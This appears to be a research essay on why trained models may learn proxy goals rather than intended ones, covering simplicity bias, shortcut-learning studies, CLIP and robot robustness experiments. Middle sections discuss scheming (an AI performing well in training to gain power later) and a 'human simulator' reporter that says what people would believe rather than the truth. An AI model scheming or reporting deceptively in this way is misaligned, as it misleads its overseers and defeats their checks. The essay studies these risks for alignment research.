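Here $h$ is the function that training found, $\hat R(h)$ is its average loss on $n$ independent training cases, and $R(h)$ is its true risk, meaning its expected loss on a new case. $P(h)$ is the weight given to $h$ before training, and the weights of all functions sum to at most 1. The failure probability $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee is wrong, and logarithms are natural.

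The proof starts with a single function $h$ chosen in advance. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its true risk exceeds its training risk by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. Each function gets its own margin $t$, chosen so that this bound equals $P(h)\delta$. Solving for $t$ gives the square root in the formula. Because the weights $P(h)$ add to at most 1, the chance that any function exceeds its margin is at most $\delta$. The guarantee therefore holds for whichever function training selects.

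If a function that takes $K$ bits to specify has a weight of $2^{-K}$, then $\log 1/P(h)$ is about $0.69K$. With a million training cases and a failure probability of 5%, the margin is 2.6 percentage points for a function of 2,000 bits and 8.3 points for one of 20,000 bits. At two million bits it is 83 points, which is almost useless. With only 10,000 cases, even the 2,000-bit function has a margin of 26 points. Reducing the failure probability from 5% to 0.1% barely widens these margins, since it only raises $\log 1/\delta$ from 3.0 to 6.9.

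The size of a trained network's compressed file, with a small correction, gives an upper limit on its description length. Wilson cites a calculation by Lotfi and colleagues showing, with at least 95% confidence, that a network with millions of parameters that classifies small photographs has an error rate of no more than 16.6%. The formula for this error limit does not include the number of parameters, so a larger network can have a stronger guarantee than a smaller one if it fits the data as well and compresses to a smaller file.

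The true risk in this theorem is the average loss over the distribution that produced the training cases. Suppose the blue-bin rule takes 1,000 bits and the intended rule takes 3,000. After a million practice rooms without a mistake, the theorem bounds the error of the blue-bin rule at 1.9% and that of the intended rule at 3.2%, with 95% confidence. The proxy gets the stronger guarantee, which is correct because neither rule ever fails in a practice room, but the guarantee does not extend to the customer's building, where the recycling bins are green.

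## When the intended goal is simpler than the proxy

A stronger bias towards simple functions favours whichever goal is simpler, and that may be the proxy. A toy model shows how much this could matter. It is only an illustration, and its numbers don't describe any real network. Suppose that, before training, a goal with a description length of $K$ bits has a probability proportional to $2^{-bK}$, where $b$ is the strength of the simplicity bias. If $b$ is 0, length makes no difference. If $b$ is 1, each extra bit halves the probability, which is roughly what Mingard and colleagues found for functions in small untrained networks. A perfectly correlated proxy fits every training case as well as the intended goal does, so the odds between them after training are

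$$\frac{P(H_R\mid D)}{P(H_P\mid D)}=2^{\,b\,(K_P-K_R)}.$$

If the intended goal is 3 bits shorter than the proxy, raising the simplicity bias $b$ from 1 to 2 moves the odds in favour of the intended goal from 8:1 to 64:1. If these are the only two possible goals, its probability rises from 89% to 98.5%. If the proxy is 3 bits shorter, the same change lowers the probability of the intended goal from 11% to 1.5%. Designers who think each goal is equally likely to be the shorter one should give the intended goal a 50% chance, however strong the bias is.

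Making a network larger can also change the gap between the goals' description lengths, because those lengths depend on which concepts the network already has. If a larger model turned a 3-bit advantage for the proxy into a 3-bit advantage for the intended goal, the odds at $b=2$ would go from 64:1 against the intended goal to 64:1 in its favour, with the same training data and strength of bias.

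### Evidence that shortcuts are easier to learn

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built data sets in which several features each predicted the label perfectly but differed in complexity. They measured a feature's complexity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. One piece is enough if all positive examples lie above zero and all negative ones below, while five bands of alternating classes require four.

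A network trained on one simple feature and 249 complex ones used only the simple one. It performed just as well when the researchers shuffled all the complex features among the test examples, but did no better than guessing when they shuffled the simple one. Networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy with them once the researchers removed the simple one.

In another test, the simple feature was right 95% of the time, while each complex feature was always right. Networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on new examples. They scored over 98% on the training examples, so they had probably memorized most of the exceptions. Tripling the networks' width or adding a second hidden layer made almost no difference.

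Harshay Shah and colleagues also proved, for a simplified version of the task, that networks with one hidden layer rely on the simple feature even if they have far more units than they need. Morwani, Batra and colleagues later rigorously defined this bias and established it for such networks in general in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023).

Simple features also benefit from a head start. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* studies a network where the intended feature is whether two inputs match and the shortcut is a single third input. Early in training, both features grow at similar proportional rates, but the shortcut soon has a large lead because it needs only one input. Once the network is confident in the majority of cases, where the shortcut works, those cases produce hardly any gradient, and the intended feature almost stops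 growing.

The exceptions can eventually revive it. In the paper's idealized calculation for a single unit, if a share $a$ of the cases are exceptions, the intended rule grows at the rate

$$2a(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{a}.$$

This is about 0.40 when exceptions make up 10% of cases, 0.09 at 1% and 0.014 at 0.1%. It approaches zero as exceptions disappear, so longer training would not help against a perfectly correlated proxy. In simulations with enough exceptions, some units learned the intended rule, while others kept the shortcut.

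A feature can also be easy to learn without having a short description. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). In the paper's main experiments, two features were equally simple, but one had a much stronger signal. Some reliance on a shortcut is reasonable if it carries information, so the paper compared each network with the best possible classifier. Networks often relied on the stronger signal more than that classifier did, and sometimes preferred it even when it was less reliable. This bias was small in linear networks, larger in networks with one nonlinear hidden layer, and larger still in networks with more layers.

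For very wide networks with one hidden layer, Hermann and colleagues derived an approximate rule for this trade-off. The network relies more on the feature with the larger product $\alpha\mu$, where $\alpha$ is the feature's signal strength and $\mu$ increases with its reliability. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a $\mu$ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a $\mu$ of 1.04. So the network relies more on the less reliable feature if that feature's signal is more than about 24% stronger.

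They found the same pattern in images. A network that had to classify pictures by one of two coloured objects favoured the object that covered more pixels. On Waterbirds images with mismatched backgrounds, networks recognized the birds better if the researchers had shrunk the background or removed its colour. The blue-bin robot might likewise learn the colour because it fills much of the camera image, even if "recycling bin" had the shorter description.

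Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, explain how a shortcut can keep its influence after training. The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, describes how changing a network's parameters to improve one answer also changes its other answers. The kernel's eigenfunctions are the patterns that make up what a network learns, and the network learns those with larger eigenvalues faster. In a linear network whose training data fall into clusters, the largest clusters produce the largest eigenvalues. If most examples contain the shortcut, the largest clusters are the ones that contain it.

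Under simplifying assumptions, including cluster centres at right angles to each other and one unit from the origin, the size of a cluster's weight in the trained network is

$$\frac{\pi}{\sigma^2+\pi},$$

where $\pi$ is the cluster's share of the data and $\sigma^2$ is the average variance within clusters. For example, let each of two shortcut clusters hold 47.5% of the cases and each of two exceptional clusters hold 2.5%, with a variance of 0.25. The shortcut clusters then have weights of 0.66 and the exceptional ones 0.09. With no variance, all the weights would be 1. The formula already assumes unlimited data, so more cases in the same proportions would leave the weights unchanged.

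That result covers linear networks, which cannot memorize exceptions as a large nonlinear network can. But Lim and colleagues also tested ResNet-18, a common image network. They found that shortcuts in realistic image sets were worse predictors of the label than the intended features, but aligned more closely with the patterns the network learns fastest.

Most of these experiments show which features networks learn, but provide less evidence about how often real proxies are simpler than intended goals, because the researchers usually made the shortcut the easy feature on purpose. If they had called the complex feature the shortcut, the same networks would have learned the intended rule.

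### When the intended goal may be shorter

The intended goal could be a single concept while a proxy needs a list of special cases. If the designers add practice buildings with many kinds of recycling bin, each in its own colour, a proxy based on colour must list which colour to use in which building. If each entry takes 20 bits and "recycling bin" takes 100, the proxy is shorter with up to four kinds of bin and longer with six or more. The list still fits every practice room, so the data do not rule it out, but once it is longer than the intended goal, a bias towards short descriptions makes it less likely to be learned. Variety in training can therefore help even when some proxy remains perfectly correlated with the intended goal.

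A comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* makes a similar point about CoinRun. After Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels, agents became far more likely to go for it. They could instead have learned a strange rule that happened to fit those levels, such as running right except in particular layouts. A vast number of such rules were possible, but they seem more complicated than "get the coin".

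A pretrained model might need only a few bits to aim at a complex concept, because it already represents that concept. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this in *Scheming AIs* (2023), where "scheming" means an AI performing well in training in order to gain power later. *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, a section of that report, estimates how many bits a complex goal could require. Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train goal-directed systems sophisticated enough to scheme.

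If a trillion-parameter model uses at most 1% of its parameters for at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each such concept takes at most a million parameters on average. But a model that pursues some other goal will also need to understand honesty, so making honesty the goal only adds the parameters needed for a "pointer" to the concept. Fifty bits are enough to pick out any one of $2^{50}$ concepts, or about a million billion. At one parameter per bit, a simpler goal would save at most about 50 parameters compared with a goal of average complexity.

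Carlsmith concludes that differences in simplicity between goals may be very small. Whether they matter depends on how training selects for simplicity. In the explanation he finds most compelling, a simpler algorithm helps because it frees parameters for other work, and saving 50 parameters out of a trillion would make little difference. In the toy model, however, a 50-bit gap gives odds of about $10^{15}$ to 1 at $b=1$. Carlsmith does not assume that training follows a law like the toy model's, and the experiments behind that law used networks far smaller than a language model.

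Pointers to familiar concepts may also be shorter. Carlsmith imagines a database in which "pleasure" is concept 15 and "wabi-sabi", a Japanese ideal of imperfect beauty, is concept 125,355. Their positions take about 4 and 17 bits to write down, a difference that would give odds of about 8,000 to 1 in the toy model. But he doubts that a real network stores concepts this way, and the example doesn't explain why a concept that is simple to represent should also be simple to point to.

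The intended goal is most likely to be shorter when it matches a concept that the model already uses often and the available proxies need many exceptions. Collecting a coin in varied levels and following instructions in several languages are plausible examples. "Act in accordance with human values" is a less plausible one, because it may not be a single concept. For the office robot, being able to point to an existing concept doesn't show that the intended goal is shorter, since a model could point to "blue bin" as well.

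### Why honest reporting might become more complex

For honest reporting, which goal is simpler could change as models grow. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising complexity to favour the direct translator, which reports what the prediction model has inferred, over the human simulator, which predicts what a person would conclude. At first, the translator seems simpler because it needs only a mapping from each human concept to something in the prediction model, while the simulator needs a whole model of how a person reasons. Developers could also train a separate reporter for one question, such as where the diamond is, so that the translator needed only a few concepts.

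The simulator's complexity depends only on how the human pictures the world, while the translator's also depends on how the prediction model represents it. A person thinks of a diamond in a room. A small prediction model might represent solid objects, and larger ones might represent molecules, atoms or fields. With each step, the translator may need a more complicated function to turn the model's internal variables into an answer about the diamond.

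In the toy model, suppose the simulator takes 10,000 bits at every model size, while the translator takes 2,000 bits plus 1,000 for each step between the model's concepts and the human's. The translator is shorter when there are fewer than eight steps and longer when there are more. If the number of steps grows with model size, a simplicity bias would favour the translator, and so honest reports, in small models and the simulator in large ones. Experiments on small models could therefore give developers false confidence.

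Christiano and colleagues say the physics example is not very realistic and can't continue forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. They worry more about messy differences between human and machine concepts. One reason for optimism is that, if "knowledge" includes only what the predictor uses to make its predictions, the translator may never need to be much more complex than the predictor. Another is that the person being simulated might have AI assistants whose knowledge also grows, which would make the simulator more complex too.

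This argument and Carlsmith's make different assumptions about how a large model represents information. A short pointer to "the diamond is in the room" is possible only if the model has something close to that concept. If the information is spread across many variables that correspond to no human concept, the reporter has to assemble it. Huh and colleagues found similarities between the representations of larger models, which suggests that their concepts might converge, but not necessarily on human ones.

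Christiano and colleagues also considered penalizing computation time, which might favour honesty for longer. Simulating a person takes work for every question, while a translator can reuse conclusions that the prediction model has already reached, and this reuse could save more computation as the model grows. The penalty would fail if the training questions required only easy human reasoning, because the simulator's computation time would then stay fixed while the translator's grew. Still, they found this more hopeful than penalizing complexity, since a training set with hard enough questions might preserve the translator's advantage.

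The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* give a counterexample to another proposal, which is to reward reporters whose answers vary more. A simulator could use the prediction model's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among different stories that all fit the video. If simulation is much simpler and faster than translation, this strategy is too.

### Counting goals and weighing them

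Even if the intended goal is simpler than most proxies, the proxies may together be more likely because there are so many of them. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes the general worry that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, an X is much more likely unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. Suppose the toy model has 100 perfectly correlated proxies, each 3 bits longer than the intended goal. The intended goal's probability is then 7% at $b=1$, 39% at $b=2$ and 84% at $b=3$, so a strong enough simplicity bias can outweigh the number of proxies. But if one of the proxies is shorter than the intended goal, strengthening the bias eventually favours that proxy.

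Carlsmith considers a simplicity-based version of this argument for scheming. If many different long-term goals could motivate scheming, the simplest of them might well be simpler than the goal the developers intended.

Carlsmith sees several problems with this argument. It seems to predict that an AI trained to collect gold coins could end up wanting to maximize hydrogen, if that were the simplest long-term goal, even though hydrogen played no part in training. He is sceptical of such predictions. Perhaps goals that are prominent in training are simpler to learn, but this would help the intended goal too. A schemer may also need extra parameters to reason about when to cooperate and when to defect. He thinks that schemers can probably have simpler goals, but that the advantage may be quite small.

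In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope object that "simplicity" is too ambiguous to support the conclusion. If a goal counts as simple just because the description language gives short codes to likely outcomes, then calling it simple only repeats that it is likely. Carlsmith similarly warns about what he calls "trivial simplicity". The toy model would be circular in the same way if researchers estimated $K$ from how often training produced each goal.

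Belrose and Pope also argue that the known biases of neural networks count against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, but a schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. Deep networks also behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of conditional reasoning hard to implement. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. These points apply much less to ordinary proxies such as "put items in the blue bin", which require neither sudden changes in behaviour nor long chains of reasoning.

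They also parody the simplicity argument. A network that memorizes its training examples and gives the same answer to everything else seems simpler than one that answers correctly, so the argument seems to predict memorization, yet real networks generalize. The parody leaves out the bits needed to store the memorized answers. In their example of four-digit addition, there are 19,999 possible sums, so storing the answers to 992 training problems takes about 14,000 bits. A program for addition would be much shorter, so a preference for simplicity correctly predicts generalization in this example.

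Some commenters on the essay argue that counting and simplicity amount to the same thing, because simple functions take up more of the parameter space. Another asks what counting adds once the possibilities are weighted by simplicity. In the toy model, the total depends on both the number of proxies and their lengths, so neither alone determines it.

### Conditions that favour the intended goal

A larger model's simplicity bias can favour the intended goal only if the model can represent that goal. Researchers can test this by training a small new output layer on cases where the intended goal and the proxy differ, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with image classifiers that relied on backgrounds to identify birds. If models of several sizes already contain the intended feature, the new layer should need few examples to learn to use it.

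The intended goal must also be easier to learn than the strongest proxies. Marty and colleagues' method could estimate the difference in difficulty. Researchers would train some copies of the same pretrained model in settings where only the intended goal predicts the reward, and others where only the proxy does, then add up the extra loss before each copy has learned its rule. The estimate should also account for features that are easy to learn for reasons other than having a short description, which Lim and colleagues' measure of availability could help identify.

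The gap between the extra loss for the intended goal and the extra loss for the proxy has to keep the same sign as models grow. If the loss for the intended goal rises with model size while the loss for the proxy stays level, the pattern would resemble the one Christiano and colleagues fear, and measuring only one size would not reveal it.

The evidence so far is mixed on whether larger networks have a stronger bias toward simple rules. Researchers could measure the strength of this bias, $b$, by training many networks on data that fits two rules equally well, using pairs of rules whose lengths they have already estimated. When one rule is 3 bits shorter, about 889 in 1,000 runs should learn it if $b$ is 1, and about 985 if $b$ is 2. Researchers could then vary the difference in length and plot the base-2 logarithm of the odds of learning the shorter rule against it, which would give a line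 with slope $b$. The shorter rule should depend on colour in some pairs and on shape in others, so that a general preference for colour isn't mistaken for a preference for simplicity.

The intended goal's advantage must also be large enough to outweigh all the remaining proxies together. Nobody can list every proxy, but researchers can look for clusters of behaviour among networks trained with different random seeds, or train networks to disagree on new cases. Failing to find another goal this way would be weak evidence that none exists, because the goals might lead to the same behaviour on the new cases.

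Training must also run long enough for a simplicity bias to overcome any early lead the proxy gains. Copies of the model saved throughout training can be tested on cases where the intended goal and the proxy call for different actions. The results would show whether the model is moving towards the intended goal or has settled on the proxy. These cases must stay out of the training data, because otherwise an improvement could come from training on them instead of from the bias.

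Test cases for honest reporting are hard to find because the important questions are the ones people can't answer. Developers could build a substitute test by labelling training examples from camera footage alone, in situations where the footage is accurate, while keeping a hidden record of what happened in the vault. They could then stage thefts that the camera misses and check, at several model sizes, whether the reporter's answers match the hidden record or what someone watching the footage would believe.

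## Comparisons of model size and data diversity in vision and robotics

Many of the experiments so far used small networks, or shortcuts that the researchers had built in. Large image models and robots learn from photographs and recordings with correlations that nobody designed, so researchers can't list the shortcuts in advance. But they can test many trained models on data that differ from the training data, and look for what the most reliable ones have in common.

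### Effective robustness

A model can score higher on unfamiliar images without coping better with the change. Suppose model A scores 80% on an ordinary test and 75% on a shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is better on both tests, but it loses 14 points to the shift, while A loses five. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) used this example in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* to argue for separating robustness from general accuracy.

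They plotted 78 standard classifiers trained on ImageNet, with accuracy on the ordinary test along one axis and accuracy on a shifted test along the other. With suitably scaled axes, the points fell close to a straight line. Let $\beta(x)$ be the shifted accuracy that this line predicts for a model with ordinary accuracy $x$. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is then

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)),$$

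which is the model's height above the line. One of the shifted tests was ImageNetV2, a new set of images from a repeat of the procedure that produced ImageNet's original test images. People classify both sets about equally well, yet every standard model did worse on the new one.

More data from the same distribution raised accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. Taori and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of ImageNet, from a half down to one thirty-second. Larger subsets gave higher accuracy on both the ordinary test and the unfamiliar images of ImageNetV2, but the gain on ImageNetV2 was no larger than the line predicted.

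Among the 204 models in the full comparison, the main exceptions on ImageNetV2 had trained on much more data than the standard ImageNet training set. A network trained on 11,000 kinds of object scored 2.1 points for effective robustness, and several trained on a billion Instagram photographs scored 1.5. But one network trained on 300 times the usual amount of data scored −0.23. Taori and colleagues also note that their random subsets were all smaller than ImageNet, so the amount of data might matter once a model is almost perfect on the ordinary test.

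### What made CLIP robust

A much larger gain came from CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match 400 million images with their captions. It classifies a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, but CLIP models lose about six. CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) investigates which difference was responsible for the gain.

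| Possible cause | How the researchers isolated it | Effect on effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training images | Earlier experiments with random subsets | None |
| Captions in training | Training with captions or with class labels on the same images | Little or none |
| Phrases used in testing | More than 100 combinations of phrases and class names | None beyond the effect of lower accuracy |
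| A loss that brings matching pairs together | Several losses of this kind, using ImageNet images alone | Little or none |
| Source of the images | Training on ImageNet or on photographs from the website Flickr | Large |

To test whether captions make CLIP more robust, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. A CLIP model trained on this text and a classifier trained on the usual labels fell on roughly the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy under distribution shift. Starting with the language component of OpenAI's trained CLIP raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

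They also trained two networks on about 15 million captioned photographs from Flickr. The first learned from the photographs and captions together. The second learned from the photographs alone, then from the 1.7 million whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. The first scored 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on shifted tests, and the second scored 35.7% and 18.8%. The two had similar effective robustness, well above that of networks trained on ImageNet.

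Fang and colleagues conclude that the more diverse training distribution explains nearly all of CLIP's advantage. Their experiments are stronger evidence that the source of the images matters than that diversity is the reason. The image collections differ in many ways, and the experiments did not vary diversity alone. The web images may also resemble the shifted tests, although *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) reports that removing the closest matches from the training data lowered accuracy on the most affected test by only about 11% in relative terms.

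### Why mixing sources can dilute robustness

Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, trained CLIP models on captioned images from six web sources and found that no single source was best on every test. For example, models trained on data from the stock-photo site Shutterstock did best on sketches, while those trained on data from the forum site Reddit had the highest effective robustness on objects in unusual positions and surroundings.

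The researchers mixed 7.5 million examples from Flickr with 7.5 million from LAION, a collection of captioned images from across the web. The resulting models fell on a line between those for the two sources alone, so they did not combine the sources' strengths. Using 15 million examples from each doubled the data but left the models on nearly the same line. Changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one source's line towards the other's.

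Nguyen and colleagues explain this with a simplified theory of linear classifiers. Two classes differ along some direction in the data, and training finds that direction, $\theta$, with some error. Accuracy on a test depends on the angle between $\theta$ and the test's own direction, $\theta_1$ or $\theta_2$, and on how clear the test's signal is, $s_1$ or $s_2$. With enough data and dimensions,

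$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2)\approx\frac{s_2\cos(\theta_2,\theta)}{s_1\cos(\theta_1,\theta)}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns an accuracy into a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The fraction is the slope of the line. The number of training examples cancels out of it, so more data of the same kind raises both accuracies without changing the relation between them. Training on a mixture of sources gives the average of their directions, weighted by the number of examples, so its slope lies between theirs.

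For example, suppose two equally clear tests have directions 60 degrees apart. Training on a source that points the same way as the first test gives a slope of 0.5, so a model that scores 97.7% on the first test will score 84% on the second. A source halfway between the tests gives a slope of 1, so a model with the same first score will also score 97.7% on the second. An equal mixture of the two sources points 15 degrees away from the first test and gives a slope of about 0.73, which puts the second score at about 93%.

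The mixture is still better than the weaker source, so adding varied data can help even when the result is worse than the best source alone. The proportions matter, as they did for the pooled ice-cream records from two cities. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing each source separately and taking more from the better ones. They also prove, within the same theory, that selecting examples with a more robust model makes the model trained on them more robust.

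### Animals on unusual backgrounds

The tests used for CLIP were mostly variants of ImageNet, which might not reveal the shortcuts that CLIP learns from the web. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, therefore built a test called CounterAnimal. Unlike Waterbirds, it uses unaltered wildlife photographs. The team sorted them by background and kept 45 kinds of animal that one CLIP model recognized much less often on some backgrounds than on others. That model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only 70.9% of those on grass. The test has 7,174 photographs with the easier backgrounds and 5,926 with the harder ones.

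The team then tested other publicly available CLIP models. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the easy to the hard photographs for two model sizes. The number in each collection's name is roughly how many images it contains, in millions (M) or billions (B).

| Training data | ViT-B/16 (smaller) | ViT-L/14 (larger) |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 20.9 | 17.6 |
| LAION-2B | 20.0 | 16.0 |
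| DataComp-1B, strictly filtered | 16.1 | 9.4 |
| DFN-2B, strictly filtered | 14.4 | 10.2 |

Five times as much LAION data reduced the drop by less than two points. The stricter filtering of DataComp-1B reduced it by about four to seven points compared with LAION-2B, even though DataComp-1B is smaller. Adding parameters also reduced the drop among models trained on LAION-2B, from 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.6 for the largest model. This is evidence against any general claim that size can't reduce reliance on a shortcut. It fits the theory for imperfectly correlated proxies, since a large web collection presumably includes some animals on unusual backgrounds.

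The largest model's accuracy fell by fewer percentage points partly because it recognized objects better overall. ViT-B/16 misclassified 26.8% of the easy photographs and 46.8% of the hard ones, or 1.75 times as many. The largest model misclassified 12.4% and 23.0%, or 1.85 times as many. By this measure, unusual backgrounds harmed the largest model just as much, though it made fewer mistakes on both sets of photographs. However, Wang and colleagues report that larger models and filtered data still help when they measure effective robustness.

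The team selected photographs that were difficult for a CLIP model, which also affects the results. A ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet lost only 10.0 points, half as many as the CLIP model of that size trained on LAION-2B. Because of how the photographs were selected, the smaller loss does not show that ImageNet training is better in general, but it does suggest that different training data lead to different shortcuts.

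Choosing test images that a model gets wrong could also exaggerate the effect of size. Taori and colleagues studied a test made only of images that one network had misclassified. Among more accurate networks, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight on this test. To limit such effects, Wang and colleagues excluded the design and training dataset of the model used to select their images from their analysis of scale, but other CLIP models may share that model's weaknesses.

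Later work questions how much of the drop comes from backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested a method that isolates the animal from its surroundings, and the gaps for two CLIP models stayed at around 10 and 6 points. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes much of the difference to viewpoint, the animal's size in the picture and confusion between similar species. However, a different kind of test supports the finding about model size. In *From What to How* (2025), larger CLIP models were consistently better at distinguishing real examples of a class from images that merely contained something associated with it.

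### Separating quantity from variety

CLIP's developers found that model size did not affect effective robustness on variants of ImageNet, whereas Wang and colleagues found that it did on CounterAnimal. The two results concern different tests, so both may be right. But comparing finished models is a poor way to settle such questions, because the models differ in several ways. OpenAI's training set and LAION-2B differ in size, source and filtering, and nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the first. Even where the training data match, developers may have trained a large model for longer or with different settings than a small one. There is often only one trained copy of each model, so a difference between them may be due to chance. A fall in accuracy also doesn't show whether a model uses a proxy, or which one.

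A controlled experiment can avoid most of these problems. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained networks from scratch to recognize two attributes of a simple picture, such as its colour and shape. Each attribute had $n$ possible values, and each value appeared in training with only $k$ values of the other attribute. With four colours, four shapes and $k=2$, training covers eight of the 16 combinations, and the other eight are used for testing. If $k$ were 1, each colour would appear with only one shape in training, so colour would be a perfect proxy for shape.

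Adding pictures of the same combinations, which differed only in details such as position and rotation, did not improve accuracy on the missing combinations. Adding new combinations did, and so did adding more possible colours and shapes. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the failure, since the researchers deliberately gave the networks an advantage by using the test pictures to choose the best version of each one.

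Uselis and colleagues found that with enough variety, networks came to represent a picture as a sum of separate parts, one for its colour and one for its shape. Such a network can handle a red circle it has never encountered, because

$$\text{red circle}=\text{red square}-\text{blue square}+\text{blue circle}.$$

A network with this structure provably needs only two combinations per value to generalize perfectly. Large pretrained models, including CLIP, did better than chance on unseen combinations but not perfectly, which suggests that they only partly have this structure.

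### Counting demonstrations and environments

In robot learning, researchers can count demonstrations separately from the environments where they were recorded. For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), people used hand-held grippers to demonstrate tasks such as pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad. The researchers trained robots to imitate demonstrations from up to 32 environments, each with its own object, and tested them with new objects in eight new environments. Evaluators scored each attempt, and the highest possible average was 1.

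The shortfall from a perfect score followed an approximate power law,

$$1-\text{score}\approx\beta X^{-\alpha},$$

where $X$ is the number of environment-object pairs and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. No such law held for the number of demonstrations when the environments and objects stayed the same. Performance levelled off at about 400 demonstrations with eight pairs, 800 with 16 pairs and 1,600 with 32 pairs, or about 50 per pair. In a separate test with 16 environments and 64 objects, it levelled off at 800 demonstrations, although the researchers had more than 6,400.

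The researchers then collected 50 demonstrations in each of 32 environments for two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. The robots succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of attempts in new environments. Variety also has diminishing returns. By the fitted law, reaching a score of 0.99 at placing the mouse would take 1,191 pairs, a prediction they did not test.

They also varied the size of the network while keeping the demonstrations fixed. For pouring water, the score was 0.66 with a small pretrained image-processing network, 0.81 with a medium one and 0.90 with a large one. The large network scored only 0.03 when it started from random weights, so parameters alone were not enough. Enlarging the part that chooses the movements did not help, and the scores from smallest to largest were 0.88, 0.90 and 0.83.

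These experiments separate the effects of data quantity and variety better than any comparison of finished CLIP models, but they measured only success, so they don't show why a robot failed. A robot that spills water in a new kitchen may have relied on some feature of the kitchens it was trained in, or it may handle unfamiliar bottles poorly.

*Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) reports that a wider range of tasks helped robots more than extra demonstrations of each task. But variety among the people giving the demonstrations could be harmful, because they performed the same movements at different speeds.

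### A robot that followed the camera

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) instructed three large robot models, in simulation, to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently tried to pick up a can of Coke instead. This looks much more like goal misgeneralization than a spill does, because the models attempted a different task that they had learned in training.

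The models had trained on Open X-Embodiment, which combines data sets from many laboratories and contains more than a million recordings. The spoon and Coke tasks came from different data sets. Only 165 of the collection's roughly 182,000 tasks appear in more than one data set, so a robot can often infer the task from the scene without using the instruction.

Xing and colleagues measure this kind of correlation for two equally large data sets. Let $u$ be the task and $v$ an irrelevant feature such as the camera's viewpoint. If the data sets share no tasks and no viewpoints, and the two vary independently within each data set, the correlation is

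$$\frac{2I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}=\frac{4}{C+4}.$$

$I$ is the information, in bits, that the viewpoint gives about the task, $H$ is variety in bits, and $C$ is the variety of tasks plus the variety of viewpoints, summed over both data sets. The formula does not include the number of recordings. If each data set has a single task and viewpoint, $C$ is 0 and the correlation is 1. $C$ rises to 8 and the correlation falls to one-third if each has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints.

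More variety within each data set weakens this shortcut but doesn't remove it. A model can still tell from the viewpoint which data set a recording came from, which narrows eight possible tasks to four. To break that link, the data sets must overlap. Xing and colleagues give a second formula, in which the correlation disappears if all tasks and viewpoints occur in both data sets, but whether it disappears also depends on how often each occurs. Suppose one data set is 90% task A and 90% left camera, and the other is 90% task B and 90% right camera. Even if both tasks and both viewpoints occur in each data set, a recording from the left camera still has an 82% chance of showing task A.

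In simulations with 200 demonstrations per task, robots trained on too narrow a range of viewpoints relied completely on the viewpoint, while those trained on a wide enough range within each data set sometimes succeeded at the right task. But when the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten and gave each task its own, one model's success rate in the test fell to zero, because the viewpoint now identified the task exactly.

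They also tested a real robot arm with a pretrained model called π0. In the training recordings, the left camera always showed the arm putting a tissue bag on a plate, and the right camera always showed it putting a snack bag there. Both bags were on the table each time. When the researchers swapped the cameras, the robot followed the instruction in only 20% of trials. Evaluators rated its reliance on the camera at 0.6, on a scale where 1 means it clearly ignored the instruction. When the researchers added recordings of a third task, putting paper in a basket, from both cameras, success on the original tasks with swapped cameras rose to 75%, and reliance on the camera fell to zero. When they instead used computer-generated images to show each original task from the other viewpoint, success rose to 55%.

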